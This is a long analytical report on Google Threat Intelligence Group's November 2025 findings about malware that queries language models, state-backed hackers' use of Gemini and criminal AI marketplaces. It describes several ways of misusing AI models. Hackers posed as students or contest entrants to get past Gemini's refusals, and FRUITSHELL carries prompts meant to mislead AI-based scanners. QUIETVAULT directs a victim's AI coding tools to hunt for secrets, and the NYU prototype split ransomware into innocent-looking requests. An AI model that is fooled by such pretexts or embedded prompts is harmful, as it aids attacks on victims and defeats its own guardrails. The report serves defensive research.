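# Google Threat Intelligence Group's November 2025 report on malware that uses AI

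## What did the report say, and how could Google know it?

*GTIG AI Threat Tracker: Advances in Threat Actor Usage of AI Tools* is a report on how hackers use artificial intelligence (AI). Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), the Google unit that tracks and disrupts hackers, spies and influence campaigns, published it on 5 November 2025. GTIG's central claim was that attackers had gone beyond using AI to work faster and had begun to deploy malware (malicious software) that queries an AI system while it runs. GTIG called this "a new operational phase of AI abuse", a description that some outside researchers disputed.

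GTIG opened its report with four findings. It had identified malware families, including PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, that send requests to a language model during an attack. (A language model is the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as Google's Gemini.) Hackers had also learned to get around Gemini's safety refusals by using a respectable pretext, such as posing as students or as contestants in a hacking competition. The underground market in AI tools for criminals had matured. State-backed hackers from North Korea, Iran and China were using Gemini at every stage of an attack, from choosing victims to stealing their data.

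Google published two shorter accounts on the same day, and both put the main claim more softly. GTIG had written that adversaries "are deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations". Google (2025), in a summary on the company blog, described them as "experimenting with novel AI-enabled operations", and Joyce (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, a newsletter for security managers, wrote of "experimenting with deploying" such malware. In the report itself, GTIG labelled three of its five malware families "observed in operations", meaning that it had seen them in real attacks, and two "experimental", meaning that it knew them only from testing or as demonstrations.

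GTIG combines Google's older Threat Analysis Group with the intelligence arm of Mandiant, a security firm that Google bought in 2022. Sandra Joyce, who wrote the newsletter, is the vice-president in charge. Two months earlier, she had announced a Google "disruption unit". *Google Sharpens Its Cyber Knife* (Uren, 2025) says the unit would look for ways to break up hacking campaigns proactively. John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, gave a fairly modest summary of the findings in O'Flaherty's *AI Autopsy* (2025): "While most of this is experimental, it's a step forward from hypothetical". Billy Leonard, the group's tech lead, talked to reporters about the models that Google does not control.

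### Basic terms

A language model produces text or computer code in response to a written request, called a prompt. People usually type prompts into a chat window, but a program can also send them through an API (application programming interface), which lets one piece of software use another over the internet. The program identifies itself with an API key, a string of characters tied to an account, which the company that runs the model can revoke. Companies also use training and filters to make models refuse harmful requests. These protections are called guardrails, and a prompt designed to defeat them is called a jailbreak.

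Hackers can use AI in malware in two ways. They can ask a model for code, edit it and release it like any other malicious program. This AI-written malware doesn't need to contact a model when it runs. Model-querying malware contains prompts, which it sends to a model while running on the victim's machine. GTIG's claim of a first was about model-querying malware.

The distinction matters because of how security software works. Signature-based detection searches a file for patterns known from earlier malware. Behavioural detection watches what a program does once it runs, such as copying every document on a computer into one folder. Attackers have long used obfuscation against signatures, rewriting code so that it does the same thing but is harder to recognise or analyse. Malware that can request new code from a model might keep changing its appearance without its author's help, but it would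 still have to copy the documents. TechCentral.ie's *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive* (2025) therefore advises defenders to move from traditional static tools to software that detects anomalous activity.

### The January 2025 baseline

Google Threat Intelligence Group presented the November report as an update to its January 2025 report, *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*. For the earlier report, analysts used language models to help review prompts that known state-backed groups had entered in the Gemini web application. They sorted the requests by the stage of an attack each would help with.

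| Stage | What the attacker does | What state-backed hackers asked Gemini about |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies possible victims | The US military and US-based IT providers |
| Weaponisation | Prepares malicious code | Rewriting public malware in another programming language |
| Delivery | Gets a lure or malicious file to the victim | Text aimed at a US defence organisation |
| Exploitation | Uses a weakness to get in | Entering a Microsoft Exchange mail server with a password hash (a scrambled password) |
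| Installation | Secures a foothold | Installing an Outlook plug-in silently on all computers |
| Command and control (C2) | Directs compromised machines through servers and software | Code to read Windows event logs remotely |
| Actions on objectives | Takes or destroys what they came for | A script to extract emails from Gmail |

Hacking groups from more than 20 countries had used Gemini. GTIG counted over 20 groups backed by China, over ten by Iran, nine by North Korea and three by Russia. The Iranian groups used Gemini the most, and one of them, APT42, accounted for more than 30% of that use. Iran also produced three quarters of the prompts from influence campaigns, which try to sway online audiences by deception.

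AI helped the hackers with ordinary work like doing research, fixing code and translating text. GTIG concluded that they were "finding productivity gains but not yet developing novel capabilities". For skilled hackers, it compared the benefit to that of Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, two existing toolkits for attacks, and it thought the models of the time were unlikely to bring breakthroughs on their own. Fortune (2025) also stressed that GTIG had not seen state-backed groups use AI to discover new software flaws or invent new kinds of attack. Hackers tried to jailbreak Gemini with prompts they had found online, but it refused their requests. One group that asked for a tool to flood websites with traffic gave up after the refusal.

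The November report contains less that is new since January than its opening lines suggest. In four of its seven notes on countermeasures, GTIG described the activity as similar to January's, with gains in productivity and no novel capabilities. The January report had already described the underground market as "burgeoning". The two changes were that pretexts now sometimes got useful answers out of Gemini and that malware was contacting models by itself. Even these comparisons need some care, because the January study of Gemini covered the web application, while malware sends its prompts through an API. "First" in the November report means the first that GTIG had identified.

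### Where the evidence came from

GTIG's richest source was Gemini itself. GTIG already tracks state-backed hackers through technical signals, such as the infrastructure they use, and matches those signals with activity on Google's platforms. Once it has tied an account to a hacking group, it can examine what the group asked and how Gemini responded, which is close to direct evidence of what the hackers wanted and whether the guardrails worked. Occasionally, the exchanges also contain details that GTIG can act on. One Iranian group asked for help with a script that contained its command-and-control server's domain and an encryption key, and GTIG used this information to disrupt the group's campaign.

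Many of the prompts would be innocent from anyone else, so if GTIG has misidentified the user, there may be no misuse to report. In January, GTIG treated cover letters and questions about average salaries as probable misuse because they came from a North Korean group, and North Korea places IT workers in Western companies under false identities. In November, it acknowledged that the hacking-competition questions would have been benign from a real contestant.

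Chat records also don't show whether the code a hacker asked for was ever used against anyone. GTIG acknowledged this gap for influence campaigns, writing that it had not seen in circulation the articles that operators drafted with Gemini. In its next update, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February, GTIG wrote that its understanding of how Gemini misuse feeds into real operations had improved in the last quarter of 2025. It described a group that used Gemini to look for email addresses and soon afterwards targeted those accounts with phishing (fraudulent messages meant to extract passwords or deliver malware). The November report doesn't link most of its Gemini cases to real operations in this way.

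Malware samples are better evidence in one respect, because outsiders can inspect them. According to Axios' *AI-powered malware is here*, GTIG found PROMPTFLUX by scanning uploads to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, for code that contacted Gemini. Analysts could then read the malware's prompts, see which version of Gemini it called and notice that its author had switched off its self-rewriting function. Outside Google, Martin Kraemer of the security company KnowBe4 used VirusTotal's results to tell O'Flaherty how many scanners detected one of the other malware families.

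An upload to VirusTotal does not prove an attack, because malware authors also use the site to check whether antivirus products detect their work. Axios reported that PROMPTFLUX's author kept uploading new versions, probably for this purpose. GTIG later interpreted the uploads of HONESTCUE, another program that calls Gemini, in much the same way. A single submitter had uploaded many slightly different samples, which suggested that one developer or a small group was still testing an idea. GTIG's evidence that anyone had attacked real victims with malware that queries an AI model is PROMPTSTEAL, which it says Russian hackers used against Ukraine. This claim has some outside support, because Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, had reported the same malware under the name LAMEHUG.

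To study the criminal market, GTIG reads posts and advertisements on English- and Russian-language forums. It can learn from these what sellers offer and how they price it, but an advertisement doesn't show whether the product works or how many people bought it, and sellers have an incentive to exaggerate. The February 2026 update gives the example of Xanthorox, a service whose sellers presented it as an independent model although it relied on jailbroken commercial ones.

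Mandiant may also have supplied evidence. Its investigators help organisations after break-ins, so they see attacks from the victim's side. GTIG listed this work among its sources in the May 2026 update, also titled *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, along with Gemini and its own research. In November 2025, GTIG wrote only that its findings were "based on the broader threat landscape", so it is unclear how much of the evidence came from victims' networks.

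### The limits of Google's view

Joyce credits GTIG with "unique visibility into the misuse of AI tools", which is fair for Gemini. GTIG sees much less of how hackers use other companies' models, or models they download and run on their own machines, unless a malware sample or forum post reveals it. For example, in January GTIG found little Russian use of Gemini, most of it apparently harmless, and suggested that Russian hackers might be avoiding Western platforms to escape monitoring, running models locally, or preferring another Western model. In June it identified Russian state-backed hackers using PROMPTSTEAL, malware that called Qwen, a Chinese model, through the hosting site Hugging Face. O'Flaherty reports Leonard saying that guardrails had driven many adversaries to models from the criminal underground. If so, Google will see less of the problem on Gemini as it improves Gemini's protections.

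GTIG published few numbers. The November report does not count accounts, prompts or victims, and it lacks the January tallies of groups by country, so "continue to misuse" could describe a few dozen prompts or a few hundred thousand. Google does release victim figures in other cases. Decipher's *Google Disrupts ‘Prolific, Elusive’ China-Linked Actor* (2026) reports that Google found 53 victims of one suspected Chinese espionage group. It has disclosed less about AI-driven attacks. A year after the report, Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, noted that Google did not disclose how many organisations had fallen victim to an AI hacking system it had just described.

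Readers must also take GTIG's attributions largely on trust, because it names the group behind a Gemini account without publishing the signals it used to identify that group. The names themselves can be confusing. APT28, the Russian group behind PROMPTSTEAL, also appears as FROZENLAKE. Mandiant and the Threat Analysis Group had separate naming schemes, and The Stack, a technology news site, reported that Google began merging them only four years after signing the Mandiant deal.

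Google also has a commercial interest in how readers respond to the report. *Introducing Google Threat Intelligence* (Potti and Joyce, 2024) announced a product built partly on Mandiant's expertise, and the web page of the November report invites readers to request a demonstration. Google gains if customers find the threat alarming, and also if they believe that Gemini is hard to abuse. These interests don't make the findings false, and competitors can examine the malware samples. Bias is a greater concern for claims that only Google can check, which include nearly everything about Gemini accounts and the success of its own countermeasures.

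### What Google did in response

Google disabled accounts and projects associated with the hackers. GTIG also shared what it learned with Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. DeepMind used this to strengthen the model and its classifiers, the filters that sort acceptable requests from harmful ones.

Cutting off access can immediately affect malware that queries a model, because the malware may carry its own API key. David Sancho, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, told O'Flaherty that Google had already disabled the keys, which made new infections ineffective. This works when the model is Gemini, but Google cannot revoke a Hugging Face key or retrain Qwen. Google's two accounts of what it disabled are hard to reconcile. The report's statement that Google disabled the actor's "assets" follows its description of PROMPTFLUX. Joyce makes almost the same statement after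 discussing APT28 and PROMPTSTEAL, without explaining which assets Google could disable. Joyce concedes that there are "no direct mitigations" for AI tools that criminals develop themselves.

In all seven of the report's notes on countermeasures, GTIG says in some form that the model is now better able to refuse such requests. It offers no measure of how well this worked, such as refusal rates from before and after the changes, and does not say how many hackers came back with new accounts. Some probably did. GTIG reported in November that it had disabled APT42's accounts, yet its February 2026 update, which covers the last quarter of 2025, again describes APT42 using Gemini for phishing and to develop malicious tools, though part of that activity may predate the November action. By May 2026 GTIG was describing hackers who registered accounts automatically and cycled through them to get around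 usage limits. Programs like HONESTCUE are even harder for the classifiers to catch. GTIG acknowledged that HONESTCUE's prompt was not malicious in itself, so a filter that saw only the prompt would have had little reason to refuse it.

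## How did the malware use language models, and did it work?

The five malware families that Google Threat Intelligence Group listed in November 2025 used AI in different ways, and one of them never contacted a language model.

| Family | What it does | How it uses AI | GTIG's status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRUITSHELL | Gives an attacker remote control of a computer | Carries text meant to mislead AI-based security tools | Observed in operations |
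| PROMPTSTEAL | Steals documents and system information | Requests commands from Qwen through Hugging Face | Observed in operations |
| QUIETVAULT | Steals developers' login tokens | Sends a prompt to AI tools already on the victim's machine | Observed in operations |
| PROMPTFLUX | Installs itself behind a decoy program | Requests new versions of its own code from Gemini | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Steals files and encrypts them for ransom | Requests scripts from an open OpenAI model | Experimental |

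FRUITSHELL is a reverse shell, a program that connects a victim's computer to the attacker's server and runs the commands the server sends back. Its only AI component is a set of prompts in its code, aimed at security products that use language models to analyse suspicious files. FRUITSHELL doesn't need a model to run. The other four families query one while running, and GTIG had seen two of them, PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT, in real attacks.

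### PROMPTSTEAL

GTIG reported that the Russian group APT28 used PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine, the first time GTIG had seen malware query a language model in live operations. The victim opens what looks like a program for generating images and follows its instructions. In the background, PROMPTSTEAL contacts Hugging Face, probably with stolen API tokens, and sends written requests to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming. The model returns Windows commands that collect details of the computer and its network and copy office documents, PDFs and text files into a single folder. PROMPTSTEAL runs the commands without checking them and sends the results to the attackers' server.

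Ukraine's CERT-UA calls the malware LAMEHUG. According to its alert, *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025), the attackers took over a genuine email account, posed as a ministry representative and sent government bodies a file that looked like a PDF appendix. CERT-UA also found at least two variants that sent out the stolen data in different ways. One of them posed as an "uncensored" AI image generator. CERT-UA linked the attack to APT28 with "moderate" confidence, while GTIG named APT28 without stating a confidence level.

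GTIG says it identified APT28 using the malware in June 2025, whereas CERT-UA learned of the emails on 10 July and published its alert on 17 July. Both can be right, because GTIG described the image-generator version, while the July emails carried the version that imitated a document. GTIG may therefore have seen an earlier or separate wave. It has not explained the difference in dates, and it published its finding almost four months after the Ukrainian alert.

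PROMPTSTEAL probably worked, at least some of the time. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques, lists it as having run on victims' machines and sent out their files, although the entry relies on other organisations' reports. GTIG also saw new samples with better obfuscation and a different command-and-control method, which suggests the developers thought it was worth improving. Neither GTIG nor CERT-UA said how many victims there were or what the attackers stole.

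However, the requests left little to the model. They were fixed text that specified which folders to search and which kinds of document to copy, and a programmer could have written equivalent commands into the malware in advance. Leaving those commands out mainly helps conceal the malware, because a scanner that examines the file finds a request in English instead of a familiar series of commands.

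### PROMPTFLUX

PROMPTFLUX comes closer to the self-changing malware described in GTIG's headline claim. It opens a decoy installer to distract the victim. Its author meant it to contact Gemini regularly, request code that antivirus software would not recognise, and save the new version where Windows would run it at the next start-up. Another version was meant to have Gemini rewrite the whole program every hour while keeping the decoy, the API key and the instructions for the next rewrite. PROMPTFLUX also tries to copy itself to USB drives and shared network folders.

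PROMPTFLUX's developer had disabled its self-update function by marking it as a comment, which a computer skips. The malware saved Gemini's answers in a log file and had a limit on how many requests it could send. GTIG concluded that PROMPTFLUX was still in development or testing and had shown no ability to compromise a device or network. It did not link the malware to a known group, though the file names suggested someone who wanted money and would target victims anywhere.

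These details don't fully match GTIG's summary, which describes active operations with tools that "dynamically alter behavior mid-execution". PROMPTSTEAL was used in active operations but made the same requests each time, while PROMPTFLUX was meant to alter itself, but its author had switched that feature off. GTIG named both as examples in a finding about malware that can "obfuscate their own code to evade detection", and Axios then attributed this ability to both. GTIG added that the technique was "still nascent". Google's Mandiant later dropped the distinction between the two in *M-Trends 2026*, which describes attackers "deploying malware like PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL".

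Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware outbreak in 2017, thought security companies were exaggerating the importance of "AI slop malware". In a LinkedIn post quoted by The Hacker News (2025), he objected that PROMPTFLUX's author had wrongly assumed that Gemini knows how to evade antivirus software. Nothing in the code ensured that a new version would differ from the last or still run.

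Hutchins went further in an April 2026 interview with Expel, the security company where he works. He pointed out that malware authors were writing code that rewrites itself long before generative AI (Scholes, 2026, *AI malware*). Criminals can buy tools that do this very well, so they have little reason to switch to a worse version just because it uses AI. Security companies responded to those older tools by moving to behavioural detection.

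Lack of variation is probably PROMPTFLUX's smallest problem, because language models tend to give different answers to the same request. How well a model can write code that evades antivirus software depends on the model, so this problem could shrink as models improve. Behavioural detection is a more lasting obstacle because it could still catch PROMPTFLUX copying itself to USB drives, but it only helps organisations that have it and keep it working.

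GTIG's case for taking PROMPTFLUX seriously was mostly about the future. It called the technique "an early and significant indicator" of how attackers would use AI, and its chief analyst, John Hultquist, told O'Flaherty that "It won't be long before this is simply practical". The disabled function is good evidence of what the author wanted to build, but it doesn't show whether the finished version would have worked.

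### QUIETVAULT

QUIETVAULT's damage is the best documented of the five, though AI may have contributed little to it. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx on npm, a registry of JavaScript packages. Thousands of developers use Nx to build software. Installing a malicious version launched QUIETVAULT, which collected login tokens for npm and for GitHub, a site where developers store code. It also instructed AI command-line tools on the developer's computer to search for other secrets, then uploaded what it found to a public GitHub repository. Orca Security called this the first known supply-chain attack (an attack through software that the victim trusts) to look for installed AI tools.

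The Hacker News (2026), drawing on a Google report, describes an attack on one company that began when an Nx plugin in an employee's code editor triggered an update that ran QUIETVAULT. Two days later, a group that Google tracks as UNC6426 used the stolen GitHub token to explore the company's code repositories. The group gained full administrator rights over the company's Amazon cloud within 72 hours, partly because one account had far more permissions than it needed. The attackers copied files, shut down production servers and databases, and made the company's internal repositories public.

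Google's accounts differ on how much AI contributed to the theft. In its November table, GTIG described the theft of GitHub and npm tokens separately from the AI search, which looked for additional secrets. If so, the attackers could have obtained the crucial token without AI. But Mandiant wrote that the AI tool helped locate and steal those same tokens. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* refers to an "attempted" AI-assisted technique, and also says that the attackers used language models to automate the theft of credentials. Without the AI tool's output, it is hard to tell which account is right.

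The breach shows that Ars Technica's headline, *5 AI-developed malware families analyzed by Google fail to work* (2025), was too broad. It fits PROMPTFLUX, but QUIETVAULT stole working credentials.

### PROMPTLOCK

PROMPTLOCK came from a university laboratory. The Slovak security company ESET (2025) found samples on VirusTotal and announced it on 27 August as the first AI-powered ransomware. ESET considered it a proof of concept but called the threat it represented "very real" and a potential turning point. The Bitcoin address in its prompt reportedly belonged to Bitcoin's creator, so a criminal would have had little reason to use it to collect a ransom.

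Researchers at New York University (NYU) then told ESET about their prototype. Infosecurity Magazine reported that it was the ransomware ESET had found. ESET added an update on 3 September, saying that the prototype closely resembled its samples and supported its view that PROMPTLOCK was a proof of concept. NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* says that ESET had mistaken the prototype for an active threat, which is somewhat unfair given ESET's original wording. NYU Tandon also says that the program does not work outside a laboratory. In November, GTIG also called PROMPTLOCK a proof of concept, but listed it under a heading about "threat actors" and did not mention NYU.

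The prototype is still useful evidence because its makers measured how well it worked. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that contains instructions in ordinary language and gets its malicious code from a model. The program then asks the model to check whether the code ran properly and to correct it if necessary. The researchers tested a smaller and a larger open model on a simulated personal computer, company server and industrial controller, with ten sensitive files planted on each machine.

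| Result across the three machines | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Planted files found by the scan | 98% | 98% |
| Sensitive files correctly identified | 63% | 69% |
| Chosen files successfully attacked | 90% | 96% |
| Encryption code followed the standard | 1 of 8 cases | Every case |

The smaller model's faulty encryption usually locked the files anyway, and an attacker could often adapt the decryption program to match. In rare cases, the mistakes could make the encryption weak or the files unrecoverable, which would hurt attackers because they depend on victims believing that payment will restore their data. The larger model wrote better code but often refused to extract the contents of sensitive files, and on the company server this step succeeded as little as 10% of the time. The attack could continue without those contents, but the ransom note would be less personal.

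Raz and colleagues assumed the attacker was already inside the machine and left out techniques for avoiding security software. Their experiment shows that open models could write the main parts of a ransomware attack in 2025, but they didn't test those parts against a defended network.

### What attackers gain and lose

Generating code on demand helps attackers because the malicious commands are not in the file that a scanner examines, and they can change from one victim to the next. In their experiments, Raz and colleagues never saw a model produce identical code twice, even from the same prompt. The models also nearly always chose a suitable attack for the machine, such as stealing files from a personal computer and encrypting those on a company server. A complete run would have cost about $0.70 at OpenAI's GPT-5 prices.

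But the design adds new ways to fail. David Sancho of Trend Micro told O'Flaherty that such malware is "distinctly more prone to failure" because it needs an outside service to respond correctly. On a network where nobody uses Gemini, a connection to it is a warning sign. Fixed prompts can also give the malware away because signatures can match them. Raz and colleagues chose open models for their tests partly because keys can be revoked. The models' answers are also unpredictable. PROMPTSTEAL runs whatever Qwen returns, so a bad answer could make the theft fail. The NYU prototype's checks reduce this risk, but they require more requests, which create more traffic for defenders to notice.

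QUIETVAULT doesn't need its own API key because it uses the victim's AI tools, which may already have access to the developer's files and accounts. The security company Socket, quoted by The Hacker News, warned that this complicates detection because the malicious intent is in an ordinary-language prompt. However, this method only works if the victim has a suitable tool installed.

Attackers can also avoid revocation by using open models. GTIG's Billy Leonard told Axios that Google can add guardrails to Gemini, but worried that hackers who download open models may be able to "turn down the guardrails". The NYU results suggest that they may not always need to. Raz and colleagues used no jailbreaks. They divided the attack into small requests that looked legitimate, and the models carried out most of them. Attackers must still host an open model somewhere, however, and if it is on a remote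 server, defenders can look for the connection.

Existing scanners caught some of this malware without any special method. Martin Kraemer of KnowBe4 told O'Flaherty in November 2025 that more than a third of leading scanners on VirusTotal detected PROMPTLOCK and more than half detected QUIETVAULT. Many scanners still missed them. Security companies had also had months to study the samples, so these rates don't show how well scanners would detect a new one.

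### Later malware

The technique continued to spread in 2026, often without much purpose. In March, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined two cases. The first was a program for stealing information that used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo in four ways, none of which helped it. For example, it requested the name of an evasion technique and logged the answer without applying the technique. It also labeled its outgoing traffic as enhanced by a language model. Unit 42 called this "AI theater". The program could steal data, but by default it sent the data to an address on the same computer, so it may have been only a test.

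The second program used a model more sensibly. Before installing an attack toolkit called Sliver, it sent GPT-4 a description of the computer and asked whether it was safe to continue. In one logged run, GPT-4 returned a recommendation not to continue because a monitoring tool was present. Malware usually makes this decision using fixed lists of programs to avoid, which analysts can read to learn what the attacker is worried about. Leaving the decision to a model hides that information. Unit 42 knew of no malware in real attacks that ran its own model on the victim's machine to plan and carry out an attack, and it thought attackers still found local models difficult to deploy.

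Arctic Wolf, another security company, selected 22,331 suspicious files for signs of AI between February 2025 and February 2026. Roughly 8% contained code for contacting a model, and about 7% contained API keys. Much of the model use was "relatively primitive", such as generating names or messages. These figures count files rather than attacks, and Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) found only 12 of 405 AI-related samples on customers' computers.

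HONESTCUE, which Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) first saw in September 2025, uses Gemini for a simpler task than PROMPTFLUX does. It requests a short program that downloads and runs a file, an ordinary programming task that requires no knowledge of antivirus software. HONESTCUE compiles the code in memory, without saving it to disk, and uses it to fetch another piece of malware. GTIG thought HONESTCUE's developers had limited technical skill, and it had seen no "revolutionary paradigm shifts" from experiments of this kind. GTIG's May 2026 update mistakenly attributed PROMPTFLUX's requests for self-rewriting code to HONESTCUE.

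PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor that ESET discovered, relies on the model for more of its decisions. It sends Gemini a goal and a description of the buttons and text on the phone's screen, and Gemini returns the next tap or swipe for the malware to perform. Early reports described PROMPTSPY using this to keep itself pinned in the list of recent apps. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the goal was separate from the main prompt, so the developers probably intended to use the same mechanism for other tasks. This is a better use of a model than PROMPTSTEAL's fixed requests, because menus differ between phones, so a prepared sequence of taps can easily go wrong.

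PROMPTSPY's developers also prepared for losing their API keys. They can send new keys and server addresses to infected phones without reinstalling the malware, so revoking one key may only interrupt the malware temporarily. But they still depend on Gemini, and Google said it had disabled the assets associated with the activity. Google found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its Play store, and GTIG did not say how many phones the malware had infected.

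## What did state-backed hackers and criminals gain from AI?

State-backed hackers mostly gained speed and help with unfamiliar subjects. In the cases Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) described in November 2025, the hackers asked Gemini to explain systems they did not know, fix code and write messages to potential victims. It is harder to tell what criminals gained, because GTIG's evidence about the underground market came mainly from advertisements.

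### What the hackers asked Gemini to do

A suspected Chinese group used Gemini to learn about systems outside its usual field. Besides Windows, it asked for help with cloud services, vSphere (software that runs many virtual computers on one server) and Kubernetes (software that manages applications across many servers). The group had access tokens for Amazon's cloud and asked how to use them, presumably to get deeper into a victim's systems or steal data. It also asked for commands that would list what was running on a Kubernetes system. Public manuals cover much of this, so Gemini probably saved the group time rather than giving it secret information.

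In August 2025, APT41, another Chinese group, asked AI for help with code for several tools, including a command-and-control (C2) framework that it called OSSTUN. It also asked about obfuscation, but its questions were about two code libraries that anyone can download.

The North Korean group UNC1069 steals cryptocurrency, often by deceiving people who own it. It asked Gemini about cryptocurrency and where wallet applications store their data. It also had Gemini write Spanish messages that made work-related excuses or asked to reschedule meetings, which would help it converse with targets whose language it didn't speak well. The group tried to get code for stealing cryptocurrency too, but GTIG did not say whether Gemini provided any. Separately, GTIG saw UNC1069 use deepfakes (AI-generated images and video of real people) to impersonate figures in the cryptocurrency industry and persuade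 targets to install a backdoor disguised as a Zoom component.

UNC4899, also from North Korea, researched software flaws and ways to exploit them. GTIG inferred that the group was preparing to attack web browsers and edge devices, such as the routers that connect an organisation to the internet. GTIG put this case under a heading about attempts to develop "novel capabilities", but did not describe a working exploit.

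The Iranian group APT42 used Gemini to write and translate phishing messages, often in the name of well-known think tanks. It also tried to build a "Data Processing Agent" that would turn ordinary questions into database queries, so that someone who couldn't write queries could search sensitive personal data. APT42 described the structure of several kinds of records to Gemini so that the agent could find the owner of a phone number, trace someone's travel or list people who had something in common. GTIG did not report that the agent worked.

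### How TEMP.Zagros exposed its own server

TEMP.Zagros, an Iranian group better known as MuddyWater, lost more than it gained from at least one of its AI requests. The group had relied on public hacking tools but was starting to write its own malware, including web shells, which give an attacker control of a web server, and a command-and-control (C2) server in Python. It still reached victims through phishing emails, often sent from hijacked company accounts so that they looked genuine.

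The group used Gemini for research to support this work, and Gemini refused some of its requests. At one point the group pasted in a script and asked for help with it. The script waited for encrypted messages, decrypted them and followed the instructions inside, which could transfer files or run commands on the machine remotely. The code included the group's C2 server's domain name and the script's encryption key, so the group exposed both to Google.

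GTIG wrote that this helped it disrupt the wider campaign but did not explain how. In general, investigators can use a C2 domain to look for infected machines that contact it, and a key may let them read captured traffic. The script also let GTIG directly examine the malware the group was developing.

GTIG said that reliance on language models had caused critical security failures for hackers "in some observed instances", but it described only one example, TEMP.Zagros, in any detail. Other groups may be more careful about what they paste into a model.

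### The problem of innocent pretexts

After Gemini refused their requests, some hackers got its help by claiming an innocent purpose. This is difficult to prevent because the purpose is often the only difference between a harmless request and a harmful one. A student taking a course and an intruder with access to a vulnerable server may both ask how a known flaw works, and the correct answer is the same for both. Answering may help the intruder break in, but refusing also denies the answer to the student and to the many security staff who need to understand attacks, while the intruder can try another model.

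The details of a request don't always show whether it is malicious. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in February 2026 that the Chinese group APT31 had posed as a security researcher while asking Gemini to analyse test results for specific targets in the United States. Naming a real target is grounds for suspicion but not proof, because the people companies hire to test their defences also work on real targets, and Gemini cannot check whether the owner gave permission.

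Once Google has tied an account to a known group, it can treat the group's homework questions as hostile, but Gemini may already have answered them. Requests are also harder to connect to one person when hackers pool their accounts. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described UNC5673, a Chinese group that used relay software to combine several Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts.

### Productivity or new capability?

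GTIG judged that AI was making hackers more productive rather than giving them novel capabilities. This judgement covered the suspected Chinese group's cloud research and the work of UNC1069 and APT42. In its February 2026 update, GTIG called language models "essential tools" for state-backed hackers' research and phishing, but it still had not seen these groups achieve a breakthrough that fundamentally changed the threat. The May update found that hackers most often used models as other people do, for research and troubleshooting.

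Techniques that other hackers already used could still make a group more dangerous. Custom malware wasn't new in 2025, but GTIG considered it an advance for TEMP.Zagros. Defenders know the popular public tools well, so a group that writes its own may be harder to detect. A group that learns to work in Kubernetes has more possible victims, even if other hackers learned to do so years ago. GTIG's evidence doesn't show how much of either improvement the groups would have managed without Gemini.

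Large gains in speed may also change what is practical. In May 2026 GTIG described APT45, a North Korean group, sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check code that exploited them. GTIG thought the resulting collection of exploits would be impractical to manage without AI. Each prompt replaced fairly ordinary work, but few groups could have afforded the staff to do all of it. (The later cases of autonomous attacks and of a previously unknown flaw that criminals apparently found with AI raise a larger question, which the next section takes up.)

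The February case of UNC6418, a group that GTIG has not linked to any country, is stronger evidence than most of the November cases, which don't show what hackers did with Gemini's answers. GTIG saw UNC6418 send phishing messages to all of the accounts it had researched with Gemini, so the group probably used that research in the attack. The campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. GTIG did not say whether anyone fell for the messages, or whether UNC6418 could have found the addresses as easily with a search engine.

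GTIG had weaker evidence linking AI use to attacks by Temp.HEX, a Chinese group that used Gemini and other AI tools to compile information on people in Pakistan. The group later included similar targets in a campaign, but GTIG did not see it attack the people it had researched.

### Influence campaigns

Operators of influence campaigns also gained mainly in productivity. In November 2025, GTIG reported that they used Gemini to do research, translate text and draft articles, and asked it to help build software to automate some of their work. GTIG found no evidence that the automation had succeeded. It had not found the articles in circulation either, although an article that an operator had edited before publishing might be hard to recognise.

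By May 2026 the operators seemed to be having more success with their software, and GTIG had found probable AI content in a live campaign, though it still saw no breakthrough. The pro-Russian campaign Operation Overload took real news videos and added montages with a false message, narrated in what sounded like the journalist's own voice. GTIG suspected voice cloning because the match was so close. The campaign had long used the branding of real news organisations, so AI improved an existing technique.

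GTIG still held that view in September, according to *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026). Iranian operators were using AI to invent false personas, and a Russian group, UNC5792, had experimented with models in bots that searched Telegram channels for information that would interest the Russian authorities. But GTIG had not seen anyone successfully use interactive AI bots in a live influence campaign. These findings concern what the operators could produce and don't measure whether it changed anyone's mind.

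### What sellers advertised

Criminals without state backing can buy AI tools on underground forums. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group grouped the advertised capabilities into six types.

| Advertised capability | What a criminal might use it for |
|---|---|
| Deepfakes and image generation | Making lures or passing a bank's identity checks |
| Malware generation | Writing new malware or improving old malware |
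| Phishing kits and support | Writing convincing messages and reaching more people |
| Research and reconnaissance | Getting quick summaries of security topics |
| Technical support and code generation | Learning new skills and working faster |
| Vulnerability exploitation | Finding public research and already known flaws |

Nearly every notable tool advertised some support for phishing. This makes commercial sense because language models write fluent text in many languages and buyers need little technical skill to use it. GTIG's entry on vulnerabilities describes tools that look up existing knowledge rather than discover new flaws, so the capability is more modest than its name suggests.

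The sellers operated like ordinary software companies, promising more efficient workflows and offering guidance to new customers. Many put advertisements in a free version and charged a subscription for extra features, such as image generation, API access or entry to a Discord chat group. GTIG noted that the prices and technical features were similar to those of conventional criminal tools.

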